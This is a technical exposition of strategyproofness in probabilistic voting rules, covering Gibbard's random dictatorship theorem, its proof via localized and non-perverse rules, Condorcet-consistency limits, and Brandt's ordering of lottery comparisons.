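The guarantee matters most if voters know their own utilities but the person designing the rule does not know them. Voter 1 in the Condorcet example has a reason to lie if their utility for b is above the midpoint between their utilities for c and a, even though the two lotteries are incomparable under stochastic dominance.

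The usual objection to the strong condition, raised by Brandt and by Brandl and colleagues, is that it can disqualify a rule because of a contrived and very unlikely utility function. Suppose a voter who ranks a over b over c gets a 99% chance of a and a 1% chance of c by voting honestly, but gets b for certain by lying. The lie benefits only a voter who places b more than 99% of the way from c to a, yet it is enough for the rule to fail. The objection seems fair here. It is much weaker for the lie under the Condorcet rule, which benefits any voter who places b above the midpoint. To judge how serious a violation of the strong condition is, we have to look at which utility functions make the lie beneficial.

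Brandl and colleagues defend the weak condition partly by arguing that voters are often unsure of their own preferences over lotteries. On this account, it rules out the lies that voters could recognize as profitable from their ranking of the alternatives alone.

The weak condition also allows far more rules. One is the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. With three or more alternatives, every ex post efficient rule that meets the strong condition is a random dictatorship, which may not elect the Condorcet winner.

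The weak condition also makes impossibility theorems more informative. If a theorem shows that no rule can combine certain properties with the strong condition, every violation might still depend on unusual utilities. When the theorem assumes only the weak condition, it shows that under any rule with the other properties, some voter can sometimes gain by lying, whichever utility function consistent with their ranking they have. Brandl and colleagues chose the weak condition for their computer-aided proof for this reason.

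As a guarantee of honest voting, though, the weak condition is much less reassuring. It requires that, for each lie taken separately, some consistent utility function makes the truth at least as good. The function may differ from one lie to another, and there may be no function for which the truth is at least as good as all the lies. Balbuzanov gives an example with three lotteries, here written for a voter who ranks a, b, c:

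| Ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| First lie | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Second lie | 0.41 | 0 | 0.59 |

Neither lie strictly dominates the truth, because the first gives a slightly lower chance of a, and the second gives a lower chance of a or b. But if the voter tosses a fair coin to choose between the lies, the result is 0.35 a, 0.35 b and 0.30 c, which strictly dominates the truthful lottery. For every consistent utility function, this lottery therefore has more expected utility than the truth, so at least one of the lies does too. If a has utility 1, b has utility t and c has utility 0, the first lie is better than the truth whenever t is above 0.025, and the second is better whenever t is below about 0.37.

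We can turn this example into a voting rule that meets the weak condition. One voter's ballot alone selects the lottery. The ballot a, b, c selects the first row of the table, the two ballots with b on top select the second, and the other three select the third. For each of the six possible true rankings, neither of the other two lotteries strictly dominates the one that the honest ballot selects. Yet every expected utility maximizer who ranks a, b, c would do better by lying, though which lie to tell varies from voter to voter. This rule is artificial, and conditions between the weak and the strong one exclude it, but it shows that a weakly strategyproof rule can give every voter with a certain ranking a reason to lie.

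### One name for two conditions

The names of the two conditions are not standardized. "SD-strategyproofness" without a qualifier means the weak condition in Brandt's survey but the strong one in Lederer's 2025 paper. Research on random assignment also usually uses the unqualified term for the strong condition, often leaving stochastic dominance out of the name. For example, *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) calls the strong condition "strategy-proofness".

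| Work | Name for the strong condition | Name for the weak condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbard | strategy-proof | – |
| Bogomolnaia and Moulin | strategy-proof | weakly strategy-proof |
| Cho | sd-strategy-proofness | – |
| Brandt | strong SD-strategyproofness | SD-strategyproofness |
| Brandl and colleagues | a "stronger version" of strategyproofness | strategyproofness |
| Brandt and Lederer | strong strategyproofness | weak strategyproofness |
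| Lederer | SD-strategyproofness | – |

Whether a theorem about SD-strategyproofness is true can depend on which condition is meant. Lederer states that uniform random dictatorship is the only SD-strategyproof rule that treats all voters equally and always elects an alternative that every voter ranks first. With three or more alternatives, this holds for the strong condition but not the weak one, because the Condorcet rule is weakly SD-strategyproof, treats all voters equally and elects any unanimous favourite.

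## Which rules meet Gibbard's condition

Gibbard's condition, strong SD-strategyproofness ("strategyproof" for short), requires the lottery from a truthful ballot to dominate the lottery from every lie. Gibbard showed that every rule that meets it amounts to drawing, with fixed probabilities, from a list of simple rules. Under each simple rule, either a single voter's ballot decides or only two fixed alternatives can win. His proof starts with what happens when one voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives in their ranking.

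### Swapping two neighbours on a ballot

A rule is *localized* if swapping two adjacent alternatives on one ballot can change only their probabilities. It is *non-perverse* if moving an alternative up a ballot never lowers its probability. Under a rule with both properties, such a swap can only shift probability from the alternative that moves down to the one that moves up.

The earlier lies under proportional Borda, maximum Borda and the Condorcet rule each swapped two neighbours on a ballot. In the five-voter profile, swapping b and c under proportional Borda moved probability from b to c and left the probability of a unchanged, as localizedness requires. Under maximum Borda, the same swap raised the probability of a, which had not moved on any ballot, so that rule is not localized. The Condorcet rule is not localized either, because voter 1's swap of a and b reduced the probability of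 c to 0.

A rule can also be localized and perverse, such as the rule that draws a voter and elects that voter's least favourite alternative. Only a swap of the last two places on a ballot changes any alternative's chance of winning, but it makes the alternative that moves down more likely to win.

Gibbard's own definition of "localized" concerns groups of alternatives. If a voter reorders a ballot but keeps the same group on top, the group's total probability must not change. This is equivalent to the definition by swaps, because a voter can make any such reordering by swapping neighbours that are both inside the group or both outside it.

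### Why these two properties are enough

Gibbard's Lemma 2 states that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is localized and non-perverse.

Suppose first that the rule is strategyproof. Compare two ballots that differ only in places k and k + 1, where one ranks x above y and the other ranks y above x. For every j except k, both ballots have the same set of top j alternatives. A voter whose true ranking is either ballot must not gain by submitting the other, so the honest ballot must give this set at least as much total probability as the other ballot does. Since this holds in both directions, the totals are equal for every j except k. The probability of any alternative other than x and y is the difference between two successive totals of this kind, so it is the same under both ballots, and the rule is localized.

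A voter who truly prefers x to y ranks x last among the top k alternatives. The alternatives above x have the same total probability under both ballots, so dominance requires the probability of x to be at least as high when the voter ranks x above y. The rule is therefore non-perverse.

Now suppose the rule is localized and non-perverse, and let a voter submit any false ranking. We can turn the true ranking into the false one by swapping neighbouring alternatives. We lift the alternative ranked first on the false ballot to the top, one place at a time, then lift the one ranked second there to second place, and so on. For example, to get from a, b, c to c, b, a, we lift c past b, then c past a, then b past a.

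Alternatives that we have not yet lifted keep their true order, so each step lifts some y past an x that the voter truly prefers to y. Because the rule is localized and non-perverse, the step moves probability ε ≥ 0 from x to y and changes nothing else. This lowers the voter's expected utility by ε · [u(x) − u(y)], which is never negative for any utility function consistent with the voter's true ranking. No step raises the voter's expected utility, so the whole lie does not raise it either.

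### Drawing a voter or drawing a pair

A rule is *unilateral* if its lottery depends on only one voter's ballot. It is *duple* if there are two fixed alternatives such that every other alternative always has probability 0. A *probability mixture* chooses among several rules with fixed probabilities, which do not depend on the ballots, and applies the rule it has chosen. Gibbard's theorem is:

A PSCF is strategyproof if and only if it is a probability mixture of PSCFs, each of which is localized, non-perverse, and either unilateral or duple.

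Gibbard gives three examples. The first is uniform random dictatorship, carried out by drawing a ballot from a hat. The second draws the names of two alternatives from a hat and holds a majority vote between them, using the ballots already cast. The third tosses a coin to choose between these two procedures.

The theorem is restricted to localized and non-perverse rules because not every unilateral or duple rule is strategyproof. For example, voters can gain by lying under the unilateral rule that elects voter 1's least favourite alternative and under the duple rule that elects the loser of a majority vote between a and b.

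One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. In a mixture, the effect of a swap is the average of its effects under the component rules. If every component is localized and non-perverse, the mixture is too, so it is strategyproof by Lemma 2.

Many people would first think of a procedure that uses all the ballots to pick the best alternatives in some sensible way, and uses chance only to break ties among them. The other direction implies that, with three or more alternatives, such a procedure is strategyproof only if it is equivalent to one of Gibbard's mixtures. Maximum Borda is not equivalent to any of them, so it is not strategyproof.

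### Splitting a strategyproof rule into parts

Gibbard proves the harder direction by taking an arbitrary strategyproof rule f and measuring the effect of a swap, which is the amount of probability that moves from x to y when voter i raises y above its neighbour x.

The effect of i's swap can depend on the other voters' ballots only through which of them prefer x to y. To see this, let another voter j swap a pair of neighbours other than {x, y}. At least one of x and y is not in that pair. If y is not in it, j's swap leaves y's probability unchanged whether or not i has swapped, so y gains the same amount from i's swap whether or not j swaps. If x is not in it, the same argument applies to what x loses, which equals what y gains.

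Gibbard then shows that the effect is a sum of two numbers. One depends only on which voters prefer x to y, as the effect would in a vote between x and y. The other depends only on voter i's own ranking, as the effect would if i's ballot alone decided the outcome. Finally, he uses subtraction to separate f into parts that produce these effects.

- The constant part gives each alternative the probability it has under f when every voter ranks it last.
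- Voter i's part gives x the least that x gains from standing where i has put it instead of at the bottom of i's ballot. The minimum is over all possible ballots of the other voters.
- After we subtract these parts, the effect of swapping x and y depends only on which voters prefer x to y. Gibbard divides the remainder into one part for each pair of alternatives, calculating each part as if every voter had moved that pair to the bottom.

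For every alternative x this gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) + Σ f_{yz}(x),

where the last sum runs over all pairs y, z. Taking the minimum in voter i's part keeps the remainder from becoming negative. Each part also hands out the same total probability at every profile. Dividing a part by its total turns it into a PSCF, and the total is the probability with which the mixture uses that PSCF.

We can apply the recipe to two rules, assuming at least three voters. Under proportional Borda, moving x from the bottom of one ballot to place k adds m − k points to its score whatever the other voters do, so the voters' parts make up the whole rule, with no remainder. The *randomized Copeland rule* draws two alternatives at random and elects the one a majority prefers, tossing a coin if they tie. If all the other voters rank x last, x loses every majority comparison wherever voter i puts it. The minimum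 gain is therefore zero, so the voters' parts are zero and the pairs make up the whole rule.

### Proportional Borda, built from voters or from pairs

Some strategyproof rules can be written as a mixture in more than one way. For example, we can build proportional Borda from unilateral rules, using Gibbard's recipe, or from duple rules.

We can build it from voters by drawing a voter at random and electing the alternative ranked kth on that voter's ballot with probability 2(m − k)/(m(m − 1)). With three alternatives, these weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In the five-voter profile, b is second on three ballots and first on two, so it wins with probability 3/5 · 1/3 + 2/5 · 2/3 = 7/15.

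To build it from pairs, we draw two alternatives at random, then a voter, and elect whichever of the two the voter prefers. In the same profile, b beats a with probability 2/5 and c with probability 1. Each of the three pairs is drawn with probability 1/3, so b again wins with probability 1/3 · (2/5 + 1) = 7/15.

The results agree for any number m of alternatives because a voter who ranks x in place k prefers x to m − k others. This is both the number of Borda points that x gets from the ballot and the number of pairs in which the voter would choose x.

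Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, use a sharper version of Gibbard's theorem that Salvador Barberà proved in 1979. Under this version, every strategyproof rule that is anonymous and neutral is a mixture of a *point voting* rule and a *supporting size* rule. A point voting rule draws a voter uniformly at random and elects the alternative in place k in that voter's ranking with a fixed probability that does not increase with k. A supporting size rule draws a pair of alternatives uniformly at random and elects x over y with a probability that depends only on how many voters prefer x to y, and that never falls as this number rises. Uniform random dictatorship is the point voting rule that always elects the drawn voter's first choice. The randomized Copeland rule is the supporting size rule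 in which a bare majority is enough to win. Proportional Borda belongs to both classes.

### The random dictatorship theorem

Most of these mixtures sometimes elect an alternative that every voter likes less than some other one. Ex post efficiency excludes this, but with three or more alternatives, every strategyproof and ex post efficient PSCF is a random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this corollary of his theorem to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

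The proof needs only one consequence of ex post efficiency, *unanimity*, which means that an alternative every voter ranks first wins for certain. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) point out in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* that even this weak requirement leaves only random dictatorships.

If one of Gibbard's mixtures includes a duple rule between x and y, it violates unanimity. When every voter ranks some third alternative z first, the duple rule still elects x or y, so z does not win for certain. A unanimous mixture therefore consists of unilateral rules only.

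Each of these unilateral rules depends on only one voter's ballot. If all voters rank x first, unanimity requires every rule in the mixture to elect x. A rule that depends only on voter i's ballot ignores the other ballots, so it must elect x whenever i ranks x first. Each rule is therefore a dictatorship, and the mixture is a random dictatorship.

The proof uses the third alternative z to exclude duple rules, so this step requires at least three alternatives. With only two, simple majority rule is both duple and ex post efficient.

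The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for rules without chance also follows from the decomposition. Such a rule gives every alternative probability 0 or 1, and an average of several rules can equal 0 or 1 everywhere only if all of them agree. Every rule in the mixture is therefore identical to the original rule, so the original must be duple or unilateral. If it is unilateral, the one voter whose ballot counts can elect any possible winner by choosing the right ballot, so strategyproofness requires the rule to elect the possible winner that voter ranks highest.

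### When efficiency must hold for all utilities

Another corollary of Gibbard's concerns a stricter kind of efficiency. It requires that, for any utilities consistent with the voters' rankings, no other lottery gives every voter higher expected utility than the rule's lottery. With three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof rules that meet this requirement have one fixed dictator.

The requirement implies ex post efficiency, so the rule must be a random dictatorship. Suppose it draws voter i with a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Let i rank x first, y second and z third, and let everyone else rank z first, y second and x third. The lottery elects x with probability α and z with probability 1 − α. If voter i has utilities of 1, t and 0 for x, y and z, then i's expected utility is α. Everyone else has utility 1 for z and 0 for x, so their expected utility is 1 − α. Every voter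 is better off with y for certain if t is above α and the others' utility for y is above 1 − α.

If two voters each had a utility of 0.9 for y, electing y instead of tossing a fair coin would raise each voter's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9. But the requirement is hard to meet for a rule that uses only rankings, because the ballots would be the same if y had a utility of 0.1 for both voters, and then both would prefer the coin toss. Electing y for certain and tossing the coin are therefore incomparable under stochastic dominance for both voters.

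### Is random dictatorship a bad rule?

Gibbard regards his theorem as bad news. He calls every mixture of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to make decisions, and gives drawing a ballot from a hat as an unattractive example.

Brandt and colleagues consider the random dictatorship theorem much more positive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A fixed dictator is unacceptable for most purposes, but uniform random dictatorship gives every voter the same chance of deciding, and versions of it are used to allocate private goods. Their comparison of the two theorems seems right, but it does not address Gibbard's complaint that the rule produces poor decisions however fairly it distributes power.

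According to Brandt and colleagues, the main weakness of random dictatorship is that it cannot compromise. In an example by Dutta and colleagues, 1,000 voters choose among 1,001 alternatives. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining alternative second. Random dictatorship never elects this common second choice. If every voter gets a utility of 0.9 from it and almost none from lower-ranked alternatives, uniform random dictatorship gives each voter an expected utility of about 0.001.

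Other strategyproof rules can elect the compromise, but they rarely do. Proportional Borda and the randomized Copeland rule each elect it with a probability of about 0.002. The compromise is also a Condorcet winner, since it beats every other alternative by at least 999 votes to 1.

### Coming close to a rule without chance

A rule that always elects the alternative with the highest Borda score is not strategyproof, but a strategyproof rule might still elect alternatives that score nearly as well. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) divides the winner's expected score by the highest score in the profile and asks how large a ratio a strategyproof rule can guarantee at every profile.

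For Borda scores, choosing an alternative uniformly at random guarantees an expected score of at least 1/2 of the highest, because the average score is n(m − 1)/2 and no score can exceed n(m − 1). Proportional Borda guarantees slightly more, about 0.56 with ten alternatives and 0.505 with a hundred. Procaccia proves that the best guarantee any strategyproof rule can give approaches 1/2 as the number of alternatives grows. The same is true of Copeland scores, which count how many other alternatives an alternative beats in majority comparisons, with half a point for a tie.

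Under plurality, an alternative's score is its number of first places. Uniform random dictatorship guarantees that the winner's expected score is at least 1/√m of the highest score, where m is the number of alternatives. Suppose one of 100 alternatives has 10% of the first places and the other 99 share the rest equally. The winner's expected share is then about 1.8%, less than a fifth of the highest share. Procaccia constructs electorates, with as many voters as alternatives, in which no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 3/√m of the highest score, or 0.3 with 100 alternatives.

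The results are worst for the maximin rule, which scores an alternative by the number of voters who support it in its worst pairwise comparison. No strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 6/m. A maximin score can depend on a single comparison, which a rule that draws a pair at random is unlikely to draw.

Procaccia concedes that these results are hard to read as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. However, the ratios do not capture every difference between rules. The randomized Copeland rule is barely better than the uniform lottery by this measure, but it never elects an alternative that loses to every other, while the uniform lottery elects such an alternative with probability 1/m.

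### Condorcet winners and dominated alternatives

No strategyproof rule is Condorcet-consistent once there are three voters and three alternatives. Suppose three voters submit the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b to a Condorcet-consistent rule. Some alternative has a positive probability, and by symmetry we can assume it is a. If voter 1 swaps b and c, then c beats both a and b by two votes to one, so the rule must elect c with certainty. The probability of a falls to 0 although a has not moved in any ranking, so the rule is not localized and therefore not strategyproof.

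Brandt and colleagues show that, with three or more voters and m alternatives, the highest probability a strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner is 2/m. When there are at least three alternatives, the randomized Copeland rule is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule that achieves this.

The proof begins by averaging the rule over all ways of renaming the voters and the alternatives. The averaged rule's guarantee is at least as good as the original's. The averaged rule is also anonymous, neutral and strategyproof, so by Barberà's theorem it is a mixture of a supporting size rule and a point voting rule.

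Under a supporting size rule, x can win only if it is in the pair that the rule draws, which happens with probability 2/m. A point voting rule has a different limitation. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c and a third ranks b, c, a, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If one of the first two voters swapped a and c, b would become the Condorcet winner. A point voting rule gives b the same probability in both cases, since b's position on each ballot is unchanged. In the original profile, it must therefore give both a and b at least the probability it guarantees to a Condorcet winner. That guarantee is then at most 1/2, which is less than 2/m = 2/3. Brandt and colleagues construct similar profiles for every larger number of voters and alternatives.

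They also measure how much probability a rule can give to a *dominated* alternative, one that every voter ranks below the same other alternative.

| Rule | Probability guaranteed to a Condorcet winner | Highest probability of a dominated alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform lottery | 1/m | 1/m |
| Proportional Borda | 1/m + 1/(mn) for odd n, 1/m + 2/(mn) for even n | 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) |
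| Randomized Copeland | 2/m | 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) |

The first row holds for large enough electorates, in which a Condorcet winner may be nobody's first choice. In the five-voter profile, proportional Borda gives *a*, the Condorcet winner, exactly its guaranteed minimum of 1/3 + 1/15 = 6/15. With ten alternatives, proportional Borda and randomized Copeland can both give a dominated alternative a probability of 0.18. The uniform lottery, which ignores the ballots, does better by giving it only 0.1.

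Brandt and colleagues show that allowing a small chance of electing a dominated alternative does little to avoid the random dictatorship theorem. With m ≥ 3 alternatives, if a strategyproof rule never gives a dominated alternative a probability above (1 − ε)/m, then it is a mixture that uses a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With ten alternatives and a limit of 1%, ε is 0.9, so a random dictatorship decides at least nine times out of ten.

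With m ≥ 4 alternatives and at least five voters, a strategyproof rule that guarantees any Condorcet winner a probability of at least α must, at some profile, give a dominated alternative a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1). With ten alternatives, for example, a guarantee of 10% means that a dominated alternative sometimes has at least about an 8.9% chance of winning. The anonymous and neutral rules that achieve the best possible trade-off between these two probabilities are the mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and randomized Copeland.

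### If there is always a Condorcet winner

These limits apply to rules that must work at every profile. Many real elections have a Condorcet winner, and Brandt and colleagues, in their work on super Condorcet domains, study rules defined only on profiles that have one. They show that, with an odd number of voters and at least three voters and three alternatives, the strategyproof rules of this kind that elect each alternative with certainty at some profile are exactly the mixtures of the Condorcet rule with a random dictatorship.

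The Condorcet rule is strategyproof here because a voter who prefers b to the Condorcet winner a already ranks b above a on a truthful ballot. A false ballot cannot increase b's support against a, so it cannot make b the Condorcet winner.

This argument assumes that there is still a Condorcet winner after a voter lies. If voters can submit any ranking, a voter can gain by lying even when the true rankings produce a Condorcet winner. Suppose voter 1's true ranking is a, c, b and the other two voters rank b, c, a and c, a, b. Honest voting elects c. If voter 1 reports a, b, c instead, the majorities form a cycle, and the full Condorcet rule draws uniformly from all three alternatives. Voter 1 gains from this if their utility for c is below the average of their utilities for a and b.

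The result can't be extended much. Brandt and colleagues show that adding even one profile without a Condorcet winner leaves only random dictatorships if the larger collection of profiles is *connected*. Roughly, this means that voters can get from any profile in the collection to any other by swapping adjacent alternatives in their rankings, without leaving the collection.

More unusual rules are possible when the number of voters is even. A Condorcet winner must then beat every rival by at least two votes, so no single voter can replace it with another. For three alternatives, Brandt and colleagues give a rule that in effect removes one ballot with the Condorcet winner on top and picks a voter uniformly at random from the rest. This rule is strategyproof on profiles with a Condorcet winner, even though it puts that winner at a disadvantage. To get a simpler result, they break majority ties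 with a fixed ranking and include every profile that has a Condorcet winner after tie-breaking.

### Ballots that report utilities

Gibbard's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland showed that even if voters report utilities, every strategyproof and unanimous rule with three or more alternatives is a random dictatorship. Such a rule therefore cannot use the reported utilities to select a compromise that everyone values highly.

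Gibbard's method of proof does not carry over. When a voter changes the utility of one alternative, the probabilities of all the alternatives could change, so a proof cannot start from a property like localizedness. Dutta and colleagues give a proof that is simpler than Hylland's and begins with two voters.

Suppose voter 1 likes a best, and voter 2 likes b best and a almost as much, with utility 1 for b and 1 − η for a. Because the rule is unanimous, voter 2 could get a for certain by claiming to like it best. An honest ballot must therefore give voter 2 an expected utility of at least 1 − η. As η shrinks to zero, nearly all the probability must go to a and b. The division between them cannot depend on the rest of voter 1's utilities, since voter 1 would otherwise report whichever utilities gave a the larger share. Similar comparisons show that the division is the same for every pair of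 favourites and that no other alternative ever gets any probability. Dutta and colleagues extend the result to more voters by induction, treating two voters who cast identical ballots as one.

The proof relies on voters who care about arbitrarily small differences in utility. Dutta and colleagues also consider voters for whom any two different utilities differ by at least some fixed amount. For such voters, they construct a rule that is strategyproof and unanimous but is not a random dictatorship. But as the minimum difference shrinks to zero, rules of this kind converge to a random dictatorship at every profile where they have a limit.

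### Expected welfare

All these bounds concern the worst profile for each rule. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, compare average performance instead. They assume that voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, which treats all alternatives alike. They consider point voting rules, which elect each alternative with a probability proportional to a score based on its positions on the ballots.

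Among these rules, uniform random dictatorship has the highest expected welfare. Each rule in effect draws a voter, then draws a place on that voter's ballot and elects the candidate ranked there. The drawn voter gains most if the rule elects their favourite. The other voters' utilities are independent of this voter's ranking, so every place is equally good for them on average. The result holds whether we measure welfare by the average utility, the geometric mean or the utility of the worst-off voter.

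The comparison does not show that random dictatorship is the best strategyproof rule, because it leaves out rules that draw a pair of alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them. Suppose there are five voters and three alternatives, with utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A voter's favourite has an expected utility of 3/4 for that voter and 1/2 for each of the others, so uniform random dictatorship gives voters an average expected utility of (3/4 + 4 · 1/2)/5 = 0.55. Under randomized Copeland, which draws a pair, an average of 3.4375 of the five voters support the winner of the vote. The winner has an expected utility of 2/3 for a supporter and 1/3 for an opponent, so the average is about 0.56.

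Independence is also a strong assumption. If voters' preferences are similar, one voter's second choice may be better for the group than that voter's favourite. Armstrong and Mattei simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 alternatives placed at random points in a space, where voters prefer nearby alternatives. In some cases, drawing a voter and then choosing at random among several of that voter's top alternatives gave better results than choosing the voter's favourite.

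### Lotteries over shortlists

Some committees choose a shortlist and leave the final decision for later. In *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) study rules that return a lottery over sets of alternatives. A later procedure then picks one winner from the set that is drawn. Voters compare sets by the expected utility of the eventual winner, and lotteries over sets by stochastic dominance.

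If voters may hold their own beliefs about the relative chances of the alternatives in the later stage, every strategyproof and unanimous rule is again a random dictatorship, and the shortlist always has one member. If they expect every member of a shortlist to have the same chance, all *random bi-dictatorships* qualify. A random bi-dictatorship draws a pair of voters with fixed probabilities, possibly the same voter twice, and returns the set of their favourites. With two or three voters, or at least four alternatives, these are the only strategyproof and unanimous rules.

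The extra freedom affects the shortlist more than the final winner. If a fair draw settles the last stage, each voter in the pair has an even chance of getting their favourite, so each candidate is as likely to win as under an ordinary random dictatorship.

Karmokar and colleagues find a larger class of rules when there are exactly three alternatives and at least four voters. In these rules, the probabilities depend on which group of voters ranks each alternative first. Some of these rules are not mixtures of strategyproof rules that choose a shortlist without using chance.

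## What Brandt's survey establishes

Many rules fail Gibbard's condition, some much more badly than others. In his 2017 survey, Brandt orders these failures on a scale. He defines five ways to compare lotteries using only a voter's ranking, including stochastic dominance, and turns each into a condition on voting rules. He then places random dictatorship, the two Borda rules and maximal lotteries on the scale.

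### Five ways to compare lotteries

The examples in this table are Brandt's, for a voter who ranks a, b, c.

| Comparison | p is at least as good as q if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic dominance, narrow form (DD′) | every alternative p might elect is better than every alternative q might elect | 2/3 a, 1/3 b beats c for certain |
| Deterministic dominance (DD) | every alternative p might elect is at least as good as every alternative q might elect | 2/3 a, 1/3 b beats 1/2 b, 1/2 c |
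| Bilinear dominance (BD) | p(x) · q(y) ≥ p(y) · q(x) whenever the voter prefers x to y | 1/2 a, 1/2 b beats 1/3 a, 1/3 b, 1/3 c |
| Stochastic dominance (SD) | P(k) ≥ Q(k) for every k | 1/2 a, 1/2 c beats 1/2 b, 1/2 c |
| Pairwise comparison (PC) | p's winner is at least as likely to be better than q's winner as to be worse | 2/3 a, 1/3 c beats b for certain |

DD′ and DD depend only on which alternatives each lottery could select, so a voter can use them without knowing any probabilities. Of the two, only DD lets the lotteries share an alternative, such as b in the example.

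BD and PC both compare lotteries p and q by drawing one winner from each independently. BD requires that, for every pair of alternatives where x is better than y, p is at least as likely to elect x while q elects y as the other way round. PC adds up these probabilities over all pairs, so an advantage for p on one pair can offset a disadvantage on another. In the last example, the lottery's winner is better than b with probability 2/3 and worse with probability 1/3.

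Each comparison in the table also ranks every pair of lotteries that the comparisons above it rank, and in the same direction. DD clearly includes DD′. If DD ranks p above q, then p never elects an alternative worse than one q might elect, so the right-hand side of the BD condition is always zero. To get from BD to SD, we add up the BD inequalities over all x in the voter's top k and all y below. The result is

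P(k) · [1 − Q(k)] ≥ Q(k) · [1 − P(k)],

which simplifies to P(k) ≥ Q(k). Finally, suppose p dominates q by SD. A better winner is more likely to beat a draw from q and less likely to lose to it. So p does at least as well against q as a second, independent draw from q would, and that contest is even.

None of these steps can be reversed. Brandt's example for SD violates BD, for instance, because p(b) · q(c) is 0 and p(c) · q(b) is 1/4.

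The same order appears when we compare lotteries using voters' possible utility functions. Aziz and colleagues use the skew-symmetric bilinear functions described earlier, which measure how strongly a voter prefers one lottery to another. BD holds when a voter would prefer p under every such function consistent with the ranking, and SD when the voter would prefer p under every consistent expected utility function. PC uses a single function, which gives all preferences between two alternatives the same strength. We can rank more pairs of lotteries when the preference has to hold under fewer functions.

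PC ranks every pair of lotteries, but its ranking can conflict with expected utility. A voter with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for a, b and c has an expected utility of 2/3 from the lottery in Brandt's PC example and 0.9 from b for certain, so this voter prefers b even though PC ranks the lottery higher. PC preferences can also fail to be transitive. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, give an example for the ranking a, b, c, d. Under PC, an even chance of b or c is exactly as good as an even chance of a or d, which is exactly as good as b for certain. Yet b for certain is strictly better than an even chance of b or c.

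### From comparisons to a chain of conditions

Every way of comparing lotteries gives a weak and a strong kind of strategyproofness, just as SD does. Under a comparison that ranks more lotteries, the weak kind is harder to meet because more lies count as strict gains. The strong kind is easier to meet because it rules out lies that lead to incomparable lotteries, and fewer lies do so.

PC leaves no lotteries incomparable, so its weak and strong kinds coincide. This connects the two halves of the chain:

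strong SD ⇒ PC ⇒ weak SD ⇒ weak BD ⇒ weak DD ⇒ weak DD′.

The Condorcet rule shows that PC-strategyproofness differs from both SD conditions. In the earlier three-voter cycle, voter 1, who ranks a, b, c, could lie to replace the uniform lottery with b for certain, so the rule violates the strong SD condition. Under PC the voter is indifferent, since the uniform lottery gives a 1/3 chance of something better than b and a 1/3 chance of something worse. If a fourth alternative, d, is added at the bottom of every ballot, these chances become 1/4 and 1/2, so the same lie is a gain under PC. It is still not a gain under SD, because b for certain gives the voter no chance of a.

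Strong conditions for the comparisons below SD are too demanding to be of much use. Even uniform random dictatorship fails the strong BD condition. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b, so that honest voting gives 2/5 a, 2/5 b and 1/5 c. If one of the a, b, c voters puts b first, the lottery becomes 1/5 a, 3/5 b and 1/5 c. That voter is clearly worse off, but BD does not rank the two lotteries, because ranking the truthful lottery higher would require 2/5 · 1/5 to be at least 1/5 · 3/5 for the pair b and c. From here on, BD, DD and DD′ therefore refer to the weak conditions.

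### Four rules on the scale

Brandt rates each rule on strategyproofness, efficiency and several other properties. His entry for random dictatorship covers *random serial dictatorship*, which extends the rule to ballots with ties. Voters take turns in random order, each narrowing the remaining alternatives to their favourites.

| Rule | Strongest strategyproofness met | Strongest efficiency met | Condorcet-consistent | Randomness |
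|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | strong SD | ex post; SD without ties | no | a lot |
| Proportional Borda | strong SD | none | no | a lot |
| Maximal lotteries | DD′; DD without ties | PC | yes | some |
| Maximum Borda | none | SD | no | little |

Random serial dictatorship still satisfies the strong SD condition when ballots contain ties. In any randomly drawn order, the earlier voters determine which alternatives remain when a voter's turn comes. An honest ballot keeps the voter's favourites among these, and later voters choose only from those favourites. Lying therefore cannot improve the voter's result in any order, so it cannot improve it on average.

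Maximal lotteries are much less strategyproof. In the profile just used for random dictatorship, they give 3/5 a, 1/5 b and 1/5 c. The earlier lie by the voter who ranks c, a, b led only to an incomparable lottery, but the voters who rank b, c, a have a clearer reason to lie. Brandt and colleagues show that if one of them reports c, a, b, the lottery becomes 1/5 a, 1/5 b and 3/5 c. This moves a probability of 2/5 from the voter's last choice to their second, so the new lottery strictly SD-dominates the original for that voter.

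A different lie is a gain even under BD. If the same voter reports c, b, a, the majority for b over c shrinks from 4–1 to 3–2. The other two majorities are already 3–2, so the maximal lottery becomes uniform. The lie multiplies the probabilities of b and c, the voter's two best alternatives, by 5/3 each, and that of a by 5/9. The new lottery is better under BD because these factors never increase down the voter's ranking. The lie is not a gain under DD, since both lotteries might elect any of the three alternatives.

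Maximum Borda is not even DD′-strategyproof. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, d and two rank b, c, a, d. Then b wins with 12 points to 11 for a, 7 for c and none for d. If one of the first three voters reports a, c, d, b instead, b drops to 10 points and a wins outright. That voter prefers a to b, and each wins with certainty, so the lie benefits the voter under all five comparisons.

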